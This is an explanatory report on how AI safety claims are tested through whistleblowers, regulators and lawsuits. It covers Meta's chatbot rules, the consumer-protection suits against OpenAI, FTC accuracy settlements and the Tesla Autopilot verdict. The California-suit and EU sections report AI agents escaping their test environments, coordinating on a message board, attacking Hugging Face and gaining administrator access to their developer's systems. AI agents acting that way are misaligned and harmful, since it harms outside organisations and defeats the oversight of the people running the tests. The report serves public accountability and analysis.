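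Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman told Reuters that the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, and that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with those policies. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. The spokesman also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

An outside test, such as the *Wall Street Journal*'s earlier investigation of Meta's chatbots, could show that a chatbot had flirted with a tester posing as a teenager, but Meta could have called that a malfunction. The leaked rules made this explanation much less plausible, because staff had written down that some of the behaviour was acceptable. The rules did not show how often such conversations happened.

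Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the report, and before the end of the month 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about child safety. Meta then said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Meta clearly removed the examples because of Reuters' enquiry. It made the later changes under pressure from several sources, so the leak was probably only part of the reason for them.

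### Insiders at xAI and Anthropic

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Wiessner, 2026) reports Kim's allegations that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's expectation that xAI would test its systems properly and rejected Kim's attempts to add safeguards to the chatbot Grok. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety. xAI had published its safety framework in August 2025.

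xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and these remain allegations. If Kim can prove them, they would help show whether xAI's published rules reflected how it worked. His complaint says that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". The reference to unlawful acts is probably there because Californian law protects reports of illegality better than reports of danger. SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job.

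The most widely read warning of 2026 was less specific. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

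Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote in response that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Agreement from a senior employee who was staying is harder to dismiss than a resignation alone. But his agreement does not identify a false sentence in a risk report, so it is evidence about the company's priorities and preparedness more than about any one safety claim.

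The effect of Coxon's resignation was mainly political. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said the resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate safety bill, which was still under negotiation on September 10.

### How well the channels work

There is little good evidence from AI companies. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, rates six developers on whether they have published their whistleblowing policies. All six disclose that they have a policy, but only OpenAI gets credit for publishing it, and none publishes outcomes such as the number of reports or complaints of retaliation. The rating may now be unfair to Anthropic, since The Information reported that a later update to OpenAI's policy followed similar steps by Anthropic.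 It also measures only transparency, so a company with a bad policy could score well.

Companies' policies on employee reports differ in the channels they offer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, one company listed only human resources and outside authorities. Another listed six options, including the board and an independent third party. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show whether anyone used the channels or got an answer.

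AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many don't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One person expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. Its 2026 survey of staff at six companies, designed with Coventry University, is anonymous and makes every question optional (AIWI). That should encourage honest answers, but it makes it harder to confirm where respondents work. As a partial check, the survey includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

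Some companies were hostile to the subject itself. One sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

AIWI also reviewed six cases of named whistleblowers, including Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after a dispute over her research on AI ethics. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something. These cases don't show how often disclosure leads to change, because cases usually become famous when something happens. The sample could not have included an engineer whose internal report disappeared and who then kept quiet.

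Other industries have larger datasets. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak up and break fewer laws. AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the losses.

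*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. This figure relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts and leaves out people who reported quietly and kept their jobs, so it overstates the risk of an ordinary internal report. It is more realistic for someone considering going public under their own name. Fraud also leaves financial records that an investigator can check, whereas a weak safety test may leave few records.

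### Secrets, partial knowledge and grudges

AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that disclosures could expose trade secrets. This is a serious concern when a report describes how to steal a model or get around its weapons filters. SB 53 addresses it by protecting reports to officials but not to the press. It also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires the Attorney General to strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government.

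From January 2027, the Attorney General will publish an annual summary of employees' reports, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A family or company harmed by an AI system is therefore unlikely to learn from the summary which safety claim an insider disputed.

An insider may also misunderstand what they have seen. An engineer who finds a system that seems unmonitored may not know that another team monitors it by different means. The reasonable-belief standard protects an engineer who makes an honest mistake, and an investigator can ask the other team. The engineer can help by reporting what they saw separately from what they inferred. Managers can also have partial knowledge, like the OpenAI leaders who did not know about the agents' message board.

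Personal grievance is harder to deal with because an employee can have a real grievance and still make a true report. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

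SB 53 protects whistleblowers who had reasonable cause for a report and were punished at least partly because of it, whatever their motives. A company can still dismiss someone for unrelated misconduct if it can prove that it would have done so anyway. But these rules rarely cover concerns about children using a chatbot. Documents help more than any rule about motive. Meta had confirmed that the leaked guidelines were its own, so it could not answer them by questioning the leaker's character.

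## Government investigations and lawsuits

An employee who reports a false safety claim to a state attorney general often has only part of the evidence, but the attorney general can subpoena the rest. The developer can dispute the subpoena for months but can't lawfully ignore it, whereas it can turn away an outside reviewer or redact a review.

Most American cases about safety claims rely on consumer-protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal law, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' laws.

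### From a complaint to a lawsuit

1. **An inquiry letter.** The authority describes its concern and asks for answers. The company may refuse, but it now has notice that it should keep its records. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a coalition of states asserted that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

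2. **A subpoena.** This is a legal order to hand over documents or answer questions, and an authority can usually issue one without first proving that anyone broke the law. In its August subpoena to OpenAI, the office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "document" to include every version of a record, draft or final. Drafts are useful because an early version of a safety statement may contain a caveat that someone later took out.

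3. **Answers.** The company negotiates over scope, sends documents in batches and withholds legal advice. If it refuses to comply, the authority has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The public rarely sees any of this.

4. **A settlement, a suit or neither.** A settlement can take effect within weeks. In a suit, the authority has to prove its case, and the company can demand documents from the authority in return. Many investigations simply end, sometimes without an announcement.

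### What makes a safety claim deceptive

According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, Florida courts define a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The FTC's test is almost the same but also requires the statement to be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead. A literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves a false impression.

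Vague praise, such as "the world's most thoughtful chatbot", usually doesn't create liability because reasonable people don't rely on it. Lawyers call this puffery. But Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) warns that calling a technology "safe" in advertising, a blog post or an interview could create liability in Texas, even if the company only meant to describe its priorities. The article also cites a Texas suit against Epic Systems, the maker of the sepsis model, in which the state brought a deception claim over Epic's dealings with hospitals without mentioning consumers.

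The FTC's substantiation rule also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence the company needs depends on the kind of claim, the harm if the claim is wrong and the cost of testing it. If the company says that tests prove something, it must have those tests.

The FTC requires companies to have evidence for a claim when they advertise it, which makes safety claims much easier to challenge. An outside tester who doubts a published failure rate has to find failures, but the FTC can ask the company for its data. If a company advertises an error rate of one in 100,000 but has checked only 2,000 answers, the claim is unsubstantiated even if it later turns out to be true. The rule is much less useful against a company that publishes no numbers.

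### Settled cases about measured claims

Four completed cases show what authorities have done with accuracy claims.

| Company and product | Claim | The authority's objection | What the company agreed to | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records (Texas, 2024) | "Severe" hallucinations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases | The figures were probably inaccurate | Define and explain any advertised metric, or hire an independent auditor | None. It denied breaking the law |
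| Evolv, weapons scanners (FTC, 2024) | The scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | The company could not support the claim, and scanners had missed weapons in schools | Stop unsupported claims and let some schools cancel contracts | Neither admitted nor denied |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition (FTC, 2024) | "Zero gender or racial bias" | It lacked evidence, and error rates varied between groups in government tests | Test competently before making claims about accuracy or bias | Neither admitted nor denied |
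| Workado, detection of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | 98% accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53% | Keep evidence for its claims and notify customers | Neither admitted nor denied |

At least four major Texas hospitals were using software from Pieces when the state's Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. The best part of the agreement is that it requires Pieces to define its metric, because the advertised rate of severe errors depends on what the company counts as severe. Pieces said it had reported its rate accurately and objected to how Paxton's office described the settlement. The agreement didn't require Pieces to publish its test data, so a hospital or patient still could not learn the true rate.

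The Evolv case shows why two claims about accuracy sometimes need to be tested together. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing in October 2022. The school made its scanners more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv had advertised that its scanners could both catch weapons and ignore harmless items such as lunchboxes, but a setting that catches more weapons also flags more harmless items.

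The FTC alleged that Workado's figure was faulty for a different reason, because the company had trained its detector on academic writing but sold it for other kinds of text. Epic's figures for its sepsis model had much the same problem.

None of the four companies paid a penalty. The settlements changed what the companies could say and gave the authorities a stronger case if the companies repeated the claims, but no court found the original claims false.

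### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit is harder than those cases because it mainly concerns what OpenAI said about its private tests, which it did not sell to customers. Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

The introduction to California Attorney General Bonta's complaint paraphrases OpenAI's assurances without quoting them. The main ones follow, with the facts Bonta cites against them.

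| Assurance, as Bonta describes it | Facts alleged against it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly and watched experimental tests constantly | It ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack |
| It tested models in environments strong enough to contain them | Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, and others gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems |
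| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards from models during experiments and training |

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) names one of them, the Preparedness Framework, which Bonta says called for continuous and robust monitoring. It also reports his allegation that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and that roughly 700 of them later joined the attack.

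A court will want exact words and dates. OpenAI's description of a "highly isolated environment" is specific enough, but the company published it on July 21, after the attack. To show that OpenAI misled people beforehand, the state needs earlier statements. In February, OpenAI disclosed the limits of its internal monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. That disclosure weakens the charge that OpenAI hid the problem, but it also helps the state show that the company knew about it.

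The most valuable fact in the complaint may be that OpenAI reportedly admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No outsider had found this number, but it is hard to interpret without a definition of "losing control", which could cover both an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into another company. If OpenAI gave the number in a written answer, the state can show that answer to the court.

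#### The dispute over the subpoenas

According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state describing the messages it did receive as "external communications". If that is accurate, OpenAI had not handed over the internal messages that would show why staff let the test continue after the alert on June 27. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

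Bonta sued 47 days after serving that subpoena. Companies often negotiate for longer than that over what to produce, so a judge may regard what the state considers obstruction as ordinary bargaining. The dispute over obstruction matters less now that the state has sued, because it can seek the same messages through discovery.

#### Legal grounds and remedies

The first legal ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice is fraudulent, the state must show that it was likely to deceive members of the public. OpenAI could reply that people don't choose a chatbot because of how its maker isolates experiments. A helpful precedent for the state is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which California's Supreme Court allowed a claim over Nike's public statements about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Those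 statements also concerned company practices that customers could not check. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety. California must show that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, and Hugging Face's logs are good evidence of that. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI made a misleading statement. If California wins on nuisance but loses on deception, it will not have established that any safety claim was false.

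SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or in Headwaters Wire's account of the claims. It could still come up, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other laws. Relying on that older law avoids SB 53's good-faith exemption and narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

The penalties could also be larger than they look. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the maximum for 80 incidents and two defendants would be $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements by how widely a company spread them. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, which implies about 240,000 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give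 up profits, remove the alleged nuisance and change its practices under court order.

#### OpenAI's answer

Boone reported OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out, which is partly true. Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems, and according to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But even if other developers had the same weakness, that would not make OpenAI's assurances accurate.

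*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had improved safety since the summer. This matters for the court orders because a judge will want to know whether the conduct is likely to happen again, but it doesn't show whether earlier statements were misleading. One reason to doubt voluntary measures, included in the complaint, is that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1.

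### The suits over ChatGPT's safety for consumers

Ten other states are suing OpenAI mainly over what it told ordinary users, especially parents. Florida sued in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14, and Texas followed on October 23.

| | Florida | The eight states | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements called deceptive | ChatGPT is safe, including for teenagers, can handle complex tasks and goes through adequate safety testing | ChatGPT is safe, "trustworthy and reliable", and suitable from age 12 or 13 | ChatGPT is safe and reliable |
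| Evidence offered | Published studies, chat logs from other lawsuits, former employees' statements | Cases of harm, whistleblowers, guardrails that are easy to get around, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident | Alleged harms much like Florida's, and Altman's past remarks about AI risk |
| Other claims | Negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance | These vary. Montana adds a privacy claim and Iowa a claim about testing agents | A breach of the state's law on children's online safety |
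| Stage | Pending in mid-October | Newly filed in mid-October | No ruling by October 24 |

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight suits, and *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the Texas claims.

#### Which statements are easiest to attack

Florida quotes a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI said that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The word "helps" makes this hard to disprove, since a few working protections would be enough to make it true. The phrase "by default" is easier to challenge. Florida alleges that the free version doesn't verify ages and that parents receive alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in limited situations. OpenAI can respond that it uses software to estimate users' ages. The court would have to decide what a reasonable parent would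 understand the sentence to mean.

OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is harder to challenge because it sounds like a description of the company's values. Florida tries to make it a factual claim by alleging that OpenAI rushed testing of its GPT-4o model and ignored its own scientists' warnings. If internal documents support these allegations, OpenAI will have more difficulty defending the statement as puffery.

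The eight states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to give safety research a larger share of the company's computing power. This pledge is a better claim to challenge because it specified an amount. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI may argue that it still has time, but in 2024 it disbanded the team responsible for the work. The company's computing records could show how much it had provided.

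Florida also challenges advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm, fix cars and manage people's health, because the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI warns users of this inside ChatGPT, but a warning that people see after they sign up may not correct the impression an advertisement gave them.

#### How good the evidence is

Florida based its complaint largely on work by people who have no power to compel evidence. The complaint cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests using fictional teenage users, Common Sense Media's surveys, and the 2024 open letter by AI company employees.

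The evidence has the same limits in court as elsewhere. The 45% figure for errors about world events covers several chatbots, not ChatGPT alone. Many of the descriptions of deaths are themselves allegations from other people's lawsuits.

Saved conversations can't show whether ChatGPT caused a death, but the states don't necessarily have to prove causation for a deception claim. They have to show that OpenAI created a false impression of safety that was important to users. Florida's separate negligence and defective design claims are harder to prove because the state has to link ChatGPT to actual harm.

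The ten suits are also not independent assessments, because the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Texas's complaint accuses OpenAI of "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users (including Texans)", repeating a sentence from Florida's with the state changed. Having ten suits puts more pressure on OpenAI and gives ten courts the chance to disagree, but it adds little evidence.

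#### What Texas wants

Texas is asking for much more from OpenAI than it got from Pieces. It seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and approval of new models by a court-appointed expert (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). OpenAI could not dismiss this expert the way it could dismiss a reviewer it had invited. But the expert could block a product used across the country, and a court may be reluctant to give one person that power over marketing claims.

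Florida and Texas are both suing Altman personally. They will have to connect him to the statements or to the decisions behind them, and his position as chief executive may not be enough to do that.

A spokesperson told Smalley that OpenAI works with experts to improve ChatGPT, and called for AI policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Paxton filed the suit eleven days before an election in which he was running for the Senate. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, pointed out that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, supported Paxton's campaign. The timing and Musk's support are reasons to ask why Paxton sued this company when he did, but they have no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements were misleading.

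Florida also opened a criminal investigation, which was still under way in June. The state Attorney General's office says prosecutors opened it after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. A criminal case would require much stronger proof than the civil one.

### The European Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, whether or not a company has made a misleading statement. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing and reducing severe risks, protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents.

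The Commission can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or the source code. It can then require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information, even if the company's original public claim did not lead to a fine.

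The procedure allows a form of settlement in which a company offers measures against a severe risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The public would then get a commitment, but not necessarily a decision on whether the company had broken the law.

In October, The Next Web wrote that the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found either company at fault.

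Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in an internal test, so the exclusion seems to apply.

The better argument against applying the exclusion is that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with severe risks arising from their "development" as well as their sale and use. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the word "development" would have very little effect. This duty applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so the case could depend on how closely the July models are related to ones that OpenAI sells there. A weaker argument is that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the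 agents did reach the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned this one.

### What affected people gain and lose

People who complain to the state don't have to pay for the case, and the state doesn't have to show that any of them lost money. The state can also get evidence that they couldn't get themselves, as California did with OpenAI's count of its loss-of-control incidents.

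Affected people cannot control whether the government brings a case. In September 2025, Bloomberg News' *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to concerns about children using ChatGPT. Fourteen months later he sued the company over hacking. A parent who thought he had been too easily satisfied could not make him sue over children's safety. The Midas Project, which twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, could not force a case either.

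Authorities can also reverse a decision after a case ends. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The commission's members had changed since then, and the new administration had told the agency to review orders that might burden AI companies.

Even a fairly simple case is slow. About two years passed between the stabbing that Evolv's scanner failed to prevent and the FTC's settlement with the company. The suits against OpenAI involve more defendants, more products and harder questions about causation. ChatGPT will probably have changed several times before any court rules on what OpenAI said in 2025 or 2026.

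When a case settles, the government negotiates the terms. Some of Evolv's school customers benefited because they could cancel their contracts, but patients whose records went through the Pieces software received nothing. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition, but the money went to the state, not to the people whose faces Meta had scanned.

Affected people may not get to see the documents that investigators collect. Officials often have to keep subpoenaed business records confidential unless they use them in court, and a case may settle before then. A family that wants to know what OpenAI's staff knew about a particular danger may therefore have to file its own lawsuit to get the records.

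## Private lawsuits and the documents they bring out

A family that brings its own lawsuit against an AI developer controls the case and decides whether to settle. But the family has to find a lawyer willing to take on a very rich opponent, and it usually has to prove that the developer harmed it in particular.

### What becomes public, and when

Most American civil cases end before trial, so few go through all of these stages.

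| Stage | What happens | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims | The complaint, sometimes with redactions |
| Motion to dismiss | The company argues that it should win even if the alleged facts are true | The arguments and the ruling, but no new evidence |
| Document requests | Each side demands records and written answers from the other | Almost nothing |
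| Depositions | Lawyers question witnesses under oath | Nothing, unless someone files the transcript |
| Summary judgment | One side asks the judge to decide without a trial, and both attach evidence | Often the first internal documents |
| Settlement | The parties end the case by agreement | Often not even the amount |
| Trial | Jurors hear the witnesses and see the exhibits | Most of what the jury sees |

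The document requests and depositions make up discovery, which is the best stage for testing a safety claim and the hardest to follow from outside. The two sides exchange documents directly, so someone who reads every court filing may learn nothing about them. Companies also usually ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the material. Under such an order, a family's lawyers can read an internal email about a known fault but can't show it to a journalist or another family unless the order allows it.

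Evidence tends to become public when one side attaches it to a motion. Federal courts in California presume that the public may read such papers. A party that wants to seal evidence about the merits of a case must show "compelling reasons", and an existing protective order is not enough. To seal papers attached to a discovery dispute, the party needs to show only "good cause".

Courts can also order a developer to hand over data that no outside tester could collect. In January 2026, a federal judge in the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI upheld an order for the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A random sample of that size could show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers. But the court ordered OpenAI to produce the conversations for a copyright dispute, and the newspaper's lawyers can't simply use them to check safety claims.

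### Standing, causation and arbitration

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. In federal court, plaintiffs must show that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury, or is about to, and that a court could remedy it. Parents who have lost a child can usually do this. Someone who fears that a future model will help build a weapon probably can't, even if the fear is reasonable.

Causation is harder for the families to prove. A developer can blame the user, an existing illness or another person's crime, and the family then has to show that the product still contributed enough to count as a legal cause.

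If the family sues over a false statement, it may also have to show that someone relied on that statement. Tesla is using this point against car buyers who say it misled them about "Full Self-Driving". According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, the company argues that there is no proof that all the buyers saw the web page in question.

Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private decision-maker, usually with no jury, no public case file and no joint action with other customers. OpenAI's terms for American consumers include one, though new users can opt out. A mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration and limit its liability to $100. Customers sometimes win in arbitration. One Tesla owner recovered the $10,600 he had paid for Full Self-Driving, but the award did not apply to other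 owners.

An arbitration clause generally does not bind people who never accepted it. Outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by someone else's car, may therefore be in the strongest position to sue.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. The case concerns a car rather than a chatbot, but it reached a verdict.

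#### What Tesla said about Autopilot

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) collects many of Tesla's statements. One commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the radar would let the car brake for almost any large, dense object, even "an alien spaceship". Two days before the crash at issue, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

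The owner's manual was far more cautious, telling drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads and never to depend on the cruise control to avoid a collision. But Tesla let drivers turn Autopilot on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed.

Some of these statements look different in context. In his remarks just before the crash, Musk also said Autopilot would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so. The commercial looks worse because, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports, its footage later turned out to be staged.

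The plaintiffs' most direct challenge to these statements was a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed it before it reached the jury because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither victim had. It wasn't clear that even McGee had relied on the statements, since there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's remarks had affected his decision to buy the car.

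The statements still mattered to the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. Bloom answered that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that Tesla's promotion of the system made this danger less obvious. She also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention injury or death.

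The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot company that relies on a disclaimer. If it has spent years telling parents that its product is safe, it will have trouble arguing that they already knew it was dangerous.

#### The missing crash data

After a serious crash, a Tesla car normally compiles a "snapshot" of what its systems recorded and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla gave them video and some logs, but maintained that it had never received the full snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had produced all the log data it had.

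That summer the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a hacker known online as greentheonly then opened a copy of one computer's contents. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

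The data helped both sides. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 miles per hour was 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs could say that Autopilot had detected the danger and given no warning. But McGee had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, so Tesla could say that an attentive driver would have stopped.

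The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy. Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had acted wilfully. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), she found that Tesla had been negligent. She refused to punish the company by deciding the case against it, but made it pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and evaluating the data. The public could not read the order when she issued it, but can now.

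Electrek's earlier coverage shows that a state judge, Michael Robinson, sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations in another fatal-crash suit. Tesla had eventually produced its test documents there, but in a form the judge called "virtually useless to the plaintiffs", as Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*. This harsher ruling is sometimes attached to the present case by mistake, as in Electrek's later *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, which attributes it to the trial judge.

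The Benavides plaintiffs had the snapshot at trial only because the police had a copy. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. People suing over a chatbot may depend on the developer for evidence from the start, because if the user deleted the conversation, only the developer might still have it.

#### The verdict and the appeal

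In August 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon say they refused a confidential offer because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had behaved.

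The jury found against Tesla without formally finding that any particular statement was false. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted two main criticisms of the design, which were that Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and did too little to keep drivers attentive. The dispute over the snapshot may also have influenced them. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a "significant impact".

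Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished the company for leaving out three features that were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, camera monitoring of the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The argument is strongest on braking, because a car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there can cause a crash. It is weaker on limiting where Autopilot works, because federal investigators had recommended such limits after a fatal crash in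 2016 and Bloom found evidence that Tesla could have introduced them.

Florida's Attorney General, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cut would leave a total of about $170 million. Florida's office is meanwhile suing OpenAI, partly over defective design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) last listed the appeal as pending.

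### Garcia v. Character Technologies

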